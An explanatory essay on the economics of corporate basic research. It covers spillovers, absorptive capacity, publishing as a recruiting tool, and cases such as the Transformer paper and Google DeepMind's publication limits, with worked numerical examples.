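# Why technology companies fund science that has no obvious product

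## Why discoveries are hard to profit from, and what could make up the loss

Large technology companies pay for research in protein structure, quantum computing, chemistry and pure mathematics, some of which may never lead to anything they can sell. Research is speculative science when the firm funding it cannot name a product that would repay the cost. Companies usually defend this spending by pointing to indirect returns, which are benefits of doing or publishing research other than income from a product based on the finding. For example, a laboratory may help its owner hire good engineers or use computers that would otherwise sit idle.

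Richard Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) and Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) made the economic case that a market economy would spend too little on science. Albuquerque's *Apresentação* (2008), an introduction to a Brazilian reprint of Nelson's paper, credits the pair with opening a new stage in the economics of science. Their argument explains why a firm needs some further reason to pay for speculative science.

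### Basic, applied and speculative research

*Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) quotes the US National Science Foundation's definitions of basic and applied research. Basic research seeks fuller understanding of a subject "without specific applications in mind", while applied research seeks knowledge "to meet a specific, recognized need". Both definitions classify research by its purpose, but whether research is speculative depends on the funder's business. An advertising company that looked for a new antibiotic would be doing applied research, since the need is plain, but the work would be speculative because the company sells no drugs. A chip maker might study how electrons behave in an unfamiliar material, which is basic physics, while knowing which product it hopes to improve.

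The line between basic and applied research is blurred. Donald Stokes argued in 1997 that understanding and usefulness are separate aims and that research can have either or both. Niels Bohr studied the structure of the atom with no application in mind. Thomas Edison's laboratory at Menlo Park pursued practical results. Louis Pasteur wanted both to understand microbes and to solve the problems they caused, so Stokes named work with both aims "Pasteur's quadrant".

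Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, conceded that his early paper had relied too much on the picture of scientists who take no interest in uses. The history of the transistor changed his mind. William Shockley's team at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. To understand why, Shockley went back to the theory of semiconductors, which led to a Nobel Prize. Nelson came to think that most modern science, including most university science, belongs to fields centred on a practical purpose. A company may therefore have good grounds to expect that basic research will be useful to somebody, but it is harder for the company to get paid for that use.

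### Nelson's argument

Nelson distinguished what research is worth to everyone from what it is worth to the firm that pays for it. A firm will back a project if it expects to earn more than it spends. This rule leads to roughly the right amount of research when the aim is a particular invention that the firm can sell for close to its full value. It fails for basic research because the firm captures so little of the value.

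Basic research produces knowledge that makes later inventions cheaper, because an inventor who understands more wastes less time on approaches that fail. Some inventions are impossible without that knowledge. Albuquerque stresses Nelson's view that a firm could see a large market for an invention and still be right not to pursue it, if the science of the day made the work too expensive.

Nobody can predict which inventions a new piece of knowledge will help. Nelson gave the example of Pasteur, who accidentally gave some chickens a weak strain of chicken cholera. When he later gave the same birds a fresh culture that should have killed them, they stayed healthy, and he changed the direction of his research to find out why. The uses also tend to be scattered across industries. Akcigit and colleagues give the example of the laser. No single firm was in all the businesses that ended up using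 it, which included printers, fibre-optic communications, bar-code scanners, eye surgery and DVD players.

Nelson assumed that a firm could not charge other industries for a discovery useful to them, because the law did not allow patents on facts and laws of nature. The firm could keep the discovery secret until it had a use for it, but a rival might find the same thing, and meanwhile no one else could build on it. Nelson added that income from basic research arrives late and that many firms cannot afford the risk. For these reasons, firms stop spending on research even when more of it would still be worth its cost to society.

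He made an important exception for companies that work in many fields, because they have a better chance of using whatever turns up. The chemical company Du Pont let Wallace Carothers study very long molecules with no practical goal because it thought any breakthrough in a new branch of chemistry would probably be worth something to the company, and his work led to nylon.

Akcigit and colleagues tested this idea using 13,708 yearly observations of French firms from 2000 to 2006. Firms active in more industries spent a larger share of their research money on basic work. But using a model of the economy fitted to these data, the researchers estimated that firms failed to capture 68 per cent of the benefits that basic research in one industry brings to others. That figure depends on how the model represents the spread of knowledge, but the results broadly fit Nelson's account, in which working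 in more industries helps a firm benefit from its basic research but still leaves much of the benefit to others.

Economists use "appropriability" for the share of a discovery's total value that the firm that paid for it can keep, and "spillover" for value from the firm's research that goes to others, including rivals, without payment. Appropriability differs between fields and changes with the law. Looking back in 2006, Nelson admitted that he had been wrong about patents, because US patents by then covered isolated genes and purified proteins. He still thought such patents were bad, because they let one owner decide who may work with a piece of science.

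### Arrow's argument

Arrow reached a similar conclusion through a more abstract argument. He treated invention as the production of information and asked what happens when someone tries to sell information.

Information costs very little to share, so once it exists, society does best if everyone who can use it gets it free. But a price of zero gives nobody a reason to produce it, and any positive price leaves some people without it. This is the problem of indivisibility, in which a finding costs the same to produce no matter how many people use it.

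It is difficult to charge for information. Without legal protection, the first buyer can copy it and undercut the seller. Employees take it to other companies when they change jobs, and products on the market reveal something of how they work. Patents help only partly. Arrow imagined an inventor who discovers that a certain metal withstands great heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that purpose should pay the inventor, but so should a second inventor who is prompted by the discovery to test related metals, and everyone who benefits from the second inventor's findings. No workable patent system could collect all of these payments.

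Buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they know it, and by then they have no need to buy it. A seller with secure rights to the information could reveal it first and charge for it afterwards. If the seller lacks such rights, buyers have to guess its value, perhaps from the average worth of similar information in the past, and they will often guess badly.

Risk also discourages firms from funding research. If a firm could insure itself against failure, it might take on more risky projects, but the insurance would also weaken its incentive to succeed, much as a generous fire policy makes an owner careless about fire. Arrow saw large corporations as one partial remedy within private business, because they can insure themselves by running many projects, each small relative to total revenue.

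He expected these problems to be worst for basic research, whose results are used only in further research. It is harder to charge another laboratory for an idea it builds on than to charge a factory for a process it uses, and the idea's value is also harder to estimate.

Arrow was less hopeful than Nelson about dominant firms. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year, and an invention would cut its costs so sharply that it earned 130. The invention is worth only 30 to the monopolist. An outsider who owned the same invention and licensed it to a competitive industry could collect the full 130, because the outsider has no old profits to replace. Arrow granted that a monopolist might keep more of an invention's value than a competitive firm would, which would strengthen its incentive to invent. His objection is also weaker for speculative science, since a discovery in biology would not reduce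 a search company's existing profits, though the company has no obvious way to earn money from the discovery either.

### A project that costs 10 and creates 40

A small calculation shows how large the shortfall can be. Suppose a project costs 10 million dollars and its results are worth 40 million to everyone who uses them. Society is 30 million better off. If the firm keeps 15 per cent of the 40, it receives 6 and loses 4. A firm that cares only about profit will decline the project unless indirect returns supply at least 4. The condition for going ahead is:

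share kept × total value + indirect returns ≥ cost

| Share the firm keeps | Income from the finding | Indirect returns needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8 | 9.2 |
| 5% | 2 | 8 |
| 15% | 6 | 4 |
| 25% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 16 | 0, with 6 left over |

The project breaks even if the firm keeps a quarter of the results' value, which is the cost divided by the total value. If the firm keeps 15 per cent, the results would have to be worth about 67 million to cover the cost on their own.

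The top row is included because the economist William Nordhaus estimated that firms recover perhaps 2 per cent of the value of new technologies, according to *R and D is a huge externality*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. His estimate describes new technologies in general and may be far off for any one laboratory. If it were even roughly right for speculative science, indirect returns would have to cover nearly the whole cost.

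If the firm receives its 6 million after ten years, and could earn 7 per cent a year elsewhere, that income is worth only about 3 million today. The delay widens the gap from 4 million to about 7 million, and the firm would need to keep almost half of the total value to break even without help.

The 40 is also an average over possible outcomes, which might be a one in ten chance of a result worth 400 and a nine in ten chance of nothing. A very large company can bear that risk more easily than a small one, as Arrow's point about self-insurance implies. In practice, nobody has such a number. Nelson came to believe that both early papers had treated uncertainty too neatly, since researchers often did not imagine the path that events later took, let alone give it a probability. The calculation helps show what a justification has to achieve, but it is much less useful for choosing projects.

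### Rosenberg's question

If the argument is sound, companies should do very little basic research, yet some have done a great deal. *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* (Rosenberg, 2009; first published in 1990) examines this puzzle. Rosenberg accepted that society gains more from basic research than firms do, and noted that the federal government still paid for about two-thirds of it in the United States. He was interested in the part that companies paid for themselves.

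*Why do firms do basic research* gives several reasons, according to AcaWiki's summary. Basic research can be an ordinary investment with a very long horizon, which suits established companies that can wait. Small firms backed by venture capital may take the risk for a very large payoff, as in biotechnology. Some companies made basic findings by accident while working on practical problems, and a few of those findings won Nobel Prizes. A company's scientists may also have aims that differ from their employer's. A firm may need to take part in a research community to follow its work. Where a government is the only buyer, research can show that a supplier is competent.

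Two of these answers, a long horizon and a taste for large payoffs, are reasons to still expect income from the finding itself. Accidents explain how applied budgets produce basic results, but no manager can plan on them. A scientist's private aims may benefit the company or just cost it money. Only access to a research community and proof of competence to a buyer are indirect returns. The first is close to what economists call absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to recognise, understand and use knowledge produced elsewhere.

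Companies often have several of these motives at once. Akcigit and colleagues quote Rosenberg on Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, who did astrophysics at Bell Labs because it was relevant to microwave transmission and communication satellites. Their employer had a business reason to support the work, but that reason did not include making a prize-winning discovery.

Corporate research was already shrinking as a share of company budgets when Rosenberg wrote. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem*, report that basic and applied research together fell from 28 per cent of US corporate research and development in 1985 to under 20 per cent in 2015. They link the decline to research becoming less valuable to the firms that do it and to universities and start-ups supplying more inventions. So the returns Rosenberg listed were not enough to keep many companies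 from cutting back.

### What firms gain by publishing

A company's decision to fund science is even harder to explain when it publishes the findings, because publishing gives them to competitors. *Why do firms publish?* (Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 164 studies and groups the reasons for publishing under five headings.

- Access to outside knowledge and resources appears in 35.4 per cent of the studies. Academic scientists share data and early results more readily with people who publish in return, and other laboratories may take up a problem that the firm has described, at their own expense.
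- Attracting and keeping researchers appears in 33.5 per cent. Many scientists want to publish, and some accept lower pay for the freedom to do so.
- Reputation appears in 26.8 per cent. When a journal accepts a paper, outsiders who cannot see inside the company get some evidence of its competence.
- Support for a patent strategy appears in 20.7 per cent. A published finding is no longer new, so rivals cannot patent it. The drug company Merck disclosed data on human gene sequences in 1994 and so kept others from owning genes that might have blocked its later work.
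- Support for selling products appears in 17.1 per cent, and includes help with regulatory approval.

A study could count under several headings, and 42.1 per cent of studies gave no reason. The percentages show how often researchers have discussed a motive, not how much money it brings in. Of 72 studies that compared firms, 49 covered a single sector, typically a research-heavy one such as pharmaceuticals, biotechnology or chemicals. Their findings may not apply to a company that sells cloud computing.

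Another difficulty in using the list to defend speculative science is that a company can get at least some of the same benefits by publishing research on its own products. A reason to publish is a reason to fund research with no product in view only if product research would not serve as well.

The list is also incomplete for this purpose, because Rotolo and colleagues left out studies of basic research that do not deal with publishing, including Rosenberg's. Some indirect returns come from doing the research, whether or not anyone outside the company hears of it. A company that has bought computers for its busiest hours may have spare capacity at other times, which it can use for scientific calculations. Engineers who write software for a large simulation may produce tools that product teams can also use. Research may also keep open the chance to invest more later, a benefit economists call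 option value.

### Three questions for any justification

An executive can claim any of these benefits, and most sound plausible. A benefit should count towards the missing 4 million only if it passes three tests.

1. Does the benefit exist? There should be some sign of it in hiring, sales, costs or whatever else the company says has improved.
2. Is it additional? Additionality is the question of whether the benefit would have been absent had the firm not done the speculative work.
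3. Could the firm have bought it more cheaply another way? If so, the research is worth no more to the firm, on that score, than the price of the alternative.

A hypothetical accounting software company spends 10 million dollars a year on a group of number theorists and expects to keep 6 million from their findings. It says the group makes up the other 4 million by attracting engineers. Forty engineers joined last year, and ten of them told recruiters that the group was the reason. That is some evidence of a benefit, although some of the ten may have said so to be polite.

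The company then looks at what other offers the ten had and concludes that six would have come anyway. Suppose each of the other four is worth 500,000 dollars more to the company than the person it would otherwise have hired, a total gain of 2 million. If a signing bonus of 200,000 dollars would have persuaded each of them to come, the company can credit at most 800,000 dollars of that gain to the mathematics, because it could have hired the same engineers by paying that much in bonuses. Hiring therefore covers a fifth of the shortfall, and the company has to find the other 3.2 million elsewhere.

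## Learning from outside science, and leaking to rivals

The accounting software company that is still 3.2 million dollars short might say that its number theorists also help it keep up with mathematics done elsewhere. Any one firm does only a small part of the world's science. If its researchers notice a useful result in a university paper before competitors do, the firm gains a benefit that isn't counted as income from its own discoveries. Competitors can likewise learn from what the firm's researchers publish.

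### How doing research helps a firm learn

Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that firms do research and development to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories, as well as to produce inventions, which economists had treated as its main purpose. If a firm must do research to use what leaks from others, a larger pool of outside knowledge gives it a reason to do more. Cohen and Levinthal showed that spillovers within an industry can therefore raise the amount the industry spends on research, whereas Nelson and Arrow thought that leakage discourages it.

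A year later, Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) gave a name to this ability to recognise, understand and use outside knowledge, and argued that it depends largely on what the firm already knows. People remember new things by linking them to concepts they already have, so someone who knows a field learns more from a paper in it than someone who does not. In one experiment the paper cites, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP. This kind of knowledge builds up through practice on many related problems, so a short briefing cannot replace it.

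A company's absorptive capacity depends on more than what each employee knows, because the person who reads about a discovery is often not the person who could use it. Some companies rely on "gatekeepers", who follow outside work and explain it to their colleagues, though the colleagues need enough background to understand the explanation. Cohen and Levinthal thought relying on gatekeepers could fail when a field is changing fast and nobody knows which part of the company will need a given finding. In that case, it is better for many employees to have contact with outside work.

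Cohen and Levinthal noted that a firm can also build this ability through manufacturing experience, which helps it judge new production methods, or by sending staff for technical training. Rosenberg made a stronger case for research, calling basic research "a ticket of admission to an information network". He argued that a firm needs its own scientists to interpret published knowledge, and that it has to let them do basic research in order to keep them. *First-mover Advantage and the Private Value of Public Science* (Arora, Belenzon and Dionisi, 2021) quotes this argument at length.

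### Whether the firm has to do the science itself

As a defence of speculative science, the argument has five premises:

1. Other organisations produce science that would be valuable to the firm.
2. The firm cannot recognise or use that science without employees who know the field.
3. Those employees can keep up with the field only by doing research in it.
4. Some of that research has to be speculative, because research on the firm's own products would not teach them the same things.
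5. The extra value the firm gets from outside science is greater than the cost of the research.

The third and fourth premises are the weakest. A firm could hire people to read papers and go to conferences, recruit new PhDs who have just learned the latest methods, or wait for a start-up to show that an idea works and buy the start-up.

Arora, Belenzon and Dionisi provide some evidence for the third premise by looking at which companies' patents were the first to cite a given scientific paper. On average, patents that cite science are worth only about 3 per cent more to their owners than patents that do not, and the benefit shrinks when many firms patent in the same area. Being first to use a paper cuts that loss by about half, partly because the first user can get a broader patent. Companies that publish more research are more often first, especially with papers that turn out to be useful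 for invention. They are also more likely to be first when they already know the journal or conference where the paper appeared.

The history of statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs, shows both the advantage and its limits. In the 1970s Michael Brown and Joseph Goldstein at the University of Texas worked out how the body makes cholesterol. Many companies could read their papers, but Merck was the first to isolate a compound that worked well in people, partly because its scientists already knew one of the chemicals involved. Merck's drug went on sale in 1987. Parke-Davis then studied the structure of Merck's compound and made a more potent statin, Lipitor. It needed much less research of its own because it could start from Merck's work.

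Merck's scientists were doing drug research for a drug company, so the case does not support the fourth premise. The statistical results do not support it either, because they count papers on a firm's own products together with papers that have no obvious product. The results also show only an association, which might arise because companies with better scientists both publish more and spot useful papers sooner.

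Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, tested the alternatives more directly by separating three things that universities produce: published knowledge, PhD graduates and patented inventions. To avoid confusing cause and effect, they used changes in federal research budgets caused by the political make-up of congressional subcommittees. Those changes affect how much science universities do in a field but do not depend on how promising the field looks to companies.

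| A typical increase (one standard deviation) in | Company patents | Company publications |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant university papers | little or no change | little or no change |
| Relevant PhD graduates | up about 53% | up about 22% |
| Relevant university patents | down about 51% | down about 33% |

More published science alone made little difference to established firms, though it encouraged them somewhat in the life sciences. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's view that firms cannot absorb knowledge just by reading it. It also suggests that hiring people to read papers would achieve little unless they could use what they read. The large effect of PhD graduates suggests that recruitment is a real alternative to a firm's own speculative research. However, the graduates' dissertations resembled the firm's patents, so they brought knowledge close to its existing technology. Company publications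 also rose, which suggests that hiring trained scientists and doing research tend to go together.

Buying start-ups has drawbacks too. University inventions reduced the profits of established firms, which suggests that start-ups based on those inventions competed with established firms more than they supplied them. A firm that waits for a start-up to prove an idea may have to bid against others who can also see the proof. It also still needs people who can judge the science, though a few well-informed ones may be enough. Google bought DeepMind, now one of its best-known laboratories, in 2014.

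Historical evidence also challenges the first premise. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2021) found that American companies took up research in the 1920s and 1930s because universities could not meet their needs, especially in disciplines where American universities were behind the scientific frontier. Those companies were making up for missing outside science, which is nearly the opposite of learning from it.

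Cohen and Levinthal's theory only partly supports the fourth premise. If people learn best when new material is close to what they already know, number theorists will mainly help a company absorb number theory. That could be valuable to a company that designs encryption but nearly worthless to one that sells accounting software. Cohen and Levinthal add that a varied background is useful when nobody can tell where the next important idea will come from. This is a reason to employ some people with unusual expertise, but it does not establish how many, or that each of them needs a research programme.

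Suppose the accounting company could hire two mathematicians, at 300,000 dollars a year each, to spot the same outside results by reading papers, attending conferences and doing a little research. The company could then credit its 10-million-dollar group with at most 600,000 dollars for absorptive capacity, and other benefits would still have to justify the remaining 2.6 million.

### What rivals' use costs

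The calculation so far has treated a spillover as value that the firm fails to collect. If the value goes to a direct competitor, the firm can also lose money it was already making. The condition for going ahead with a project becomes:

share kept × total value + indirect returns − profits lost to rivals ≥ cost

The $10 million project that needed $4 million in indirect returns would need $5 million if a competitor used the finding to take $1 million of the firm's existing profits.

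Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) measured both sides of this trade-off in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*. According to a 2020 manuscript of the study, they followed 3,807 publicly traded American manufacturers from 1980 to 2015 and matched about 800,000 scientific papers by the firms' employees to the patents that cite them.

Inventors list the scientific papers relevant to a patent, so a citation gives some sign of who used the research. When a firm's own patent cites its paper, the researchers count this as internal use. When another company's patent cites it, they give the citation much more weight if the two companies sell similar products. Among firms with cited papers, other companies' patents made an average of 8.6 citations a year to each firm's research, but the figure falls to 3.1 after this weighting because much of the leakage went to companies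 that were not close competitors.

The researchers then compared each firm with itself over time, looking at how many papers it published and at its stock-market value relative to its assets, a ratio economists call Tobin's Q. A simple comparison can hide the harm from rivals, because a promising field tends to raise a firm's value and attract competitors at the same time. They therefore made a second set of estimates using state tax credits, which make research cheaper for rivals and so increase their patenting without making the science more promising. The table shows the approximate changes associated with a 10 per cent rise in citations.

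| Outcome | Firm's own patents cite its papers more | Rivals' patents cite its papers more |
|---|---|---|
| Value relative to assets, simple comparison | +0.2% | −0.3% |
| Value relative to assets, using tax credits | +2.2% | −3.8% |
| Papers published, simple comparison | +0.7% | −0.7% |
| Papers published, using tax credits | +0.9% | −1.4% |

Firms were worth more and did more research when they used their own science, but were worth less and did less when rivals used it. The researchers calculated that 0.63 of an internal citation offsets the value lost to one rival citation, but they rounded in an intermediate step, and the unrounded figures give about 0.5. Either way, a firm can gain overall despite considerable leakage if it also uses the research itself.

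The size of these effects is uncertain, and Arora, Belenzon and Sheer do not claim to have proved cause and effect. The estimates for firm value that use tax credits are only about twice their standard errors. Using tax credits corrects the figures for rivals' use, but not the figures for the firm's own use. Patent citations miss any use that never leads to a patent, which may matter more in software than in manufacturing.

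Leakage to rivals grew over the period. The rate at which rivals' patents cited corporate science rose by about 350 per cent, compared with about 150 per cent for firms' own patents. The two kinds of citation were equally common in 1990, but rival citations were twice as likely by 2015, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021). By the manuscript's estimate, the combined change could account for up to 40 per cent of the fall in corporate publications.

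The study also supports the idea of absorptive capacity. A firm's value tended to rise when its rivals published more papers and fall when they took out more patents. A firm can apparently learn from its rivals' papers, whereas their patents protect inventions that compete with its own.

### When outsiders improve the firm's work

A firm can also benefit when others use a discovery it has published. *Bread Upon the Waters* (Shvadron, 2025) studies what happened when outside scientists built on papers by American public companies between 1990 and 2012. A company's own patents had cited only 7 per cent of its papers, but for another 33 per cent they had cited later outside research that built on the paper. So a company that appears not to have used a paper may have used research that built on it.

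Good papers attract more attention from outsiders and managers, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect of outside follow-on research on a company. Shvadron therefore relied on the way journals group papers into issues, which is close to random. Before most people read journals online, a paper that shared an issue with work by famous authors was likely to get more readers. Papers that attracted more follow-on research for this reason led their companies to invest more in science, patent more successfully and keep more of their researchers. The gains were larger for companies that owned related patents and had their own research capability, and in fields that were new or had plenty of government funding.

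IBM's discovery of high-temperature superconductors can be seen as either a loss or a gain for the company. In 1986 two IBM researchers found a material that conducts electricity without resistance at a higher temperature than any known before. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer quote Andrew Odlyzko, formerly of Bell Labs, who pointed out that groups at Bell Labs and several universities made important further discoveries within weeks. If the field had become commercially significant, he argued, IBM would have had to share the profits with them. Shvadron counted 6,166 outside papers that cited the discovery. Sixteen IBM patents, with an estimated value of 146 million dollars, cited it directly, while 563 more, worth about 1.9 billion, cited the follow-on research. Outside research accounts for only part of that 1.9 billion, which is the full value of the patents, but IBM still got considerable use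 from work it did not pay for.

### The Transformer

In 2017 eight researchers working at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the Transformer, a design for neural networks. Earlier language systems mostly worked through a sentence word by word. A Transformer calculates how strongly each word bears on every other word, and can do so for all the words at once, so it trains much faster on chips that perform many calculations in parallel. OpenAI used the design for its GPT models and released ChatGPT in 2022. By 2025 investors were worried that Google had given up an early lead, according to a Financial Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

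The Transformer is a stronger argument against publishing than against funding speculative science. The researchers tested it on translation, and Google already ran a translation service, so they had a product in mind. Surprisingly, it could do much more, and as Nelson would have expected, its most valuable use was not the one that motivated the work.

Keeping "Attention Is All You Need" secret would have given Google a head start of unknown length. Other groups were working on similar ideas, and a team at the University of Montreal had published an attention method for translation in 2014. Secrecy would also have been hard to maintain as people changed jobs, and all eight authors had left Google by 2023. The value of secrecy is therefore the profit it would have protected each year, multiplied by the number of years before competitors caught up. If rivals' use of a finding costs a firm $5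 million a year, and they would have found it themselves two years later, publishing costs the firm $10 million.

If Google had kept the Transformer secret, though, it would have lost the improvements that outsiders made and published, along with some of its appeal to researchers. Neither loss can be reliably estimated. Managers in 2017 also couldn't have known that this paper would matter more than hundreds of others. To be sure of keeping it back, Google would have had to withhold most of its machine-learning research, and it would have lost the benefits of publishing its other papers.

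Google could also use the discovery, and it did so in products including its search engine, but OpenAI moved faster with a chatbot. Ideas from Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center similarly helped Apple and Microsoft, although the laser printer earned enough to recover Xerox's investment in the laboratory. When a firm publishes a discovery and is slow to build on it, rivals can still benefit, and the firm gains less from its own use to offset that loss. Secrecy would have reduced the loss, but it would not have made Google launch a product sooner.

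### Google DeepMind's publication rules

Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its laboratories, in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times, which had interviewed seven current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. It held back "strategic" papers on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators, for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper should be published. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

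The company told the newspaper that it remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing strategic and competitive interests, according to Investing.com's *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that the company said it still shared a great deal of research but acknowledged a change in policy. Some researchers had left over the restrictions.

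Delaying publication by six months is a compromise between secrecy and openness. If rivals' use of a finding costs the firm 5 million dollars a year, as in the example, the delay would save it about 2.5 million, and outside scientists could still build on the work afterwards. Generative AI changes so quickly that a six-month delay may protect much of a method's commercial value. The delay would be worth far less for a result in pure mathematics that no competitor was waiting to use.

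Concern about copying explains only some of the restrictions. Former researchers said the organisation was also reluctant to release papers that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors'. In some cases it blocked papers on weaknesses in other companies' systems because they might seem hostile, according to ITdaily. Rules like these protect the company's image and its relations with other firms, but they also make its published work a less reliable guide to what its researchers have found.

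### Publishing what is far from the product

Selective disclosure means publishing science that is far from a firm's products and withholding science that is close to them. The citation evidence gives firms a reason to do this, because the harm comes from competitors who sell similar products. An AI company that publishes a protein structure gives little help to companies with rival chatbots, but they could use a cheaper way to train language models the same week it was published.

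Data on AI publishing are consistent with firms becoming more selective, though there are other explanations. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports some evidence of a broad decline in public AI research by companies between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. That fall began before the newspaper report on DeepMind's rules.

Companies may also be moving their work to other outlets. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the industry-funded share of papers at top AI conferences rose from 0.6 per cent in 1998 to 9 per cent in 2022, although it declined after 2020. It suggests that companies were turning to cheaper and quicker ways of releasing research. A smaller share need not mean fewer papers, because *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), by Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, found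 that the total at five leading AI conferences grew tenfold between 2014 and 2024. None of these counts sorts papers by how close they are to a product, so the reported rules at Google DeepMind are more direct evidence of selective disclosure.

A firm may find it hard to tell which papers it can publish without helping rivals. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer found that papers cited by a firm's own patents received an average of 1.1 citations from other companies' patents, compared with 0.1 for the rest. The research most useful to the firm was also used most by others. Patents can help by letting a firm publish a finding while keeping some control over its use. In *(When) Does Patent Protection Spur Cumulative Research Within Firms?*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2021) found that companies did less follow-on research when a patent related to their work lost some of its protection.

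Companies can make speculative science less risky to publish by choosing what to disclose, but research far enough from a company's products to be safe to publish is also less useful for learning from outside scientists. A search company can publish number theory without helping its competitors much. For the same reason, its number theorists are unlikely to hear much at conferences that would improve its search engine.

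## Publication as a way to hire and keep researchers

A search company that lets its number theorists publish may learn little from doing so, but it may find good researchers easier to hire and keep. Some of them accept lower pay in exchange for being able to publish. Economists call this kind of wage discount a compensating differential, a difference in pay that makes up for something pleasant or unpleasant about a job.

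As a defence of speculative science, the argument has five premises:

1. The researchers a firm wants to hire value publishing.
2. They accept lower pay, or choose that firm over another, because it lets them publish.
3. Once they have joined, they do work that the firm can use.
4. Their work and the savings on their pay are worth more to the firm than what its papers give away to rivals.
5. Papers on the firm's own products would not satisfy them.

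A firm also has to avoid counting the discount twice. The 10 million dollars that the accounting software company spends on number theorists already reflects any discount on their pay, so that discount can't reduce the remaining gap of 2.6 million. The company can count a saving only on people who also do other work for it, such as programmers who accept less pay because they can spend part of the week on mathematics.

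### Comparing offers to the same scientist

Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) tested whether scientists accept less money for this freedom. A simple salary comparison can't show this, because better scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom.

Suppose an average scientist receives two offers of 80,000 dollars from firms that forbid publishing and one of 70,000 from a firm that allows it. A better scientist receives one offer of 120,000 without publishing and two of 110,000 with it. Each would give up 10,000 dollars to publish. Yet the offers that allow publishing average about 96,700 dollars, and those that forbid it average about 93,300, so publishing seems to come with higher pay.

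Stern's solution was to compare several job offers made to the same person, as Williams (2015) explains in *Scientific workforce*, a set of lecture slides for an MIT course. He surveyed biologists who were finishing their first research post after a PhD, and analysed 164 job offers to the 66 of them who had more than one. A scientist's ability is the same whichever firm makes the offer, so it cannot explain why one offer is higher than another.

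For each offer, Stern recorded the basic salary and three features of the job: whether the employer allowed publication, how strongly it encouraged it, and whether the scientist could continue research from their previous post. He combined the three features into an index of how science-oriented the job was.

When Stern compared offers to the same person, the more scientific jobs paid less, although a simple comparison across all the offers suggested the opposite, as in the example. The result held when he left out university jobs, which differ from company jobs in many other respects. Accepted and rejected offers looked similar, as did candidates with one offer and candidates with several, so the sample was probably not unusual.

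Publishing can also push salaries up. If it makes researchers more productive, they may be able to bargain for part of the gain. In Stern's model the two effects combine as follows:

change in salary = researcher's share of the extra output − value the researcher puts on publishing

If publishing makes a researcher worth 100,000 dollars more to the firm, and she captures 30 per cent of that, her salary rises by 30,000. If she values the freedom to publish at 60,000, she accepts that much less in pay, which leaves a net discount of 30,000. The firm gains 100,000 in extra output and 30,000 in lower pay, or 130,000 before the cost of running a more open laboratory. In this model the discount understates how much scientists value publishing, because the raise for higher productivity offsets part of the pay cut.

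Stern had to assume that the offers were equally serious, that each firm knew about as much about the candidate, and that the scientific jobs had no other hidden attractions. A biologist might take less money for a job that allows publishing because the job is also more secure. Williams adds that the discount could reflect career plans, since a young scientist may accept lower pay now to build a reputation that will bring higher pay later. The three features of the jobs also tended to go together, so it is hard to separate how much pay scientists give up to publish from how much they give up to choose their own research.

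Stern's study is good evidence that young biologists accepted lower salaries for jobs that let them publish. It is weaker evidence of how much researchers at an AI laboratory would give up, because Stern measured basic salary and their shares can be worth far more.

### Scientists who would give up publishing for nothing

Scientists vary widely in how much pay they would give up to be able to publish, and an average can obscure this. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for jobs. Some would not give up publishing for almost any amount of money, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would have given it up for no extra pay.

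In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists, asking the lowest salary each would accept in several industrial research jobs that differed only in publishing opportunities. The difference between a person's answers is the extra pay they would want for giving up publishing. This isolates the value of publishing better than Stern's job offers do, though people may not act as they say they would in a survey. Some respondents seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

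People who dislike being unable to publish may avoid companies altogether. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that PhD students who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science than those who preferred universities, and cared more about salary. A survey of scientists in general would therefore overstate how much less a company could pay researchers in exchange for letting them publish.

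Candidates who thought themselves highly able, or who had trained at top institutions, put a higher price on publishing, but they also expected higher salaries whatever the policy. Sauermann and Roach (2011), in *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists*, an earlier version of the 2014 paper, concluded that such people are no cheaper to hire than others if they can publish, and more expensive if they can't. For example, an outstanding researcher might ask for 220,000 dollars without publishing and 190,000 with it, while an ordinary one asks for 150,000 either way. Allowing publication saves 30,000 dollars on the outstanding researcher, who still costs 40,000 more than the ordinary one.

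These findings are compatible with Stern's. If only a few firms forbid publishing, they can hire scientists who don't mind and pay no premium. But if many do, some will have to hire scientists who mind a lot, and pay in those jobs will rise. The discount therefore depends on how many employers let scientists publish, as well as on how much scientists want to.

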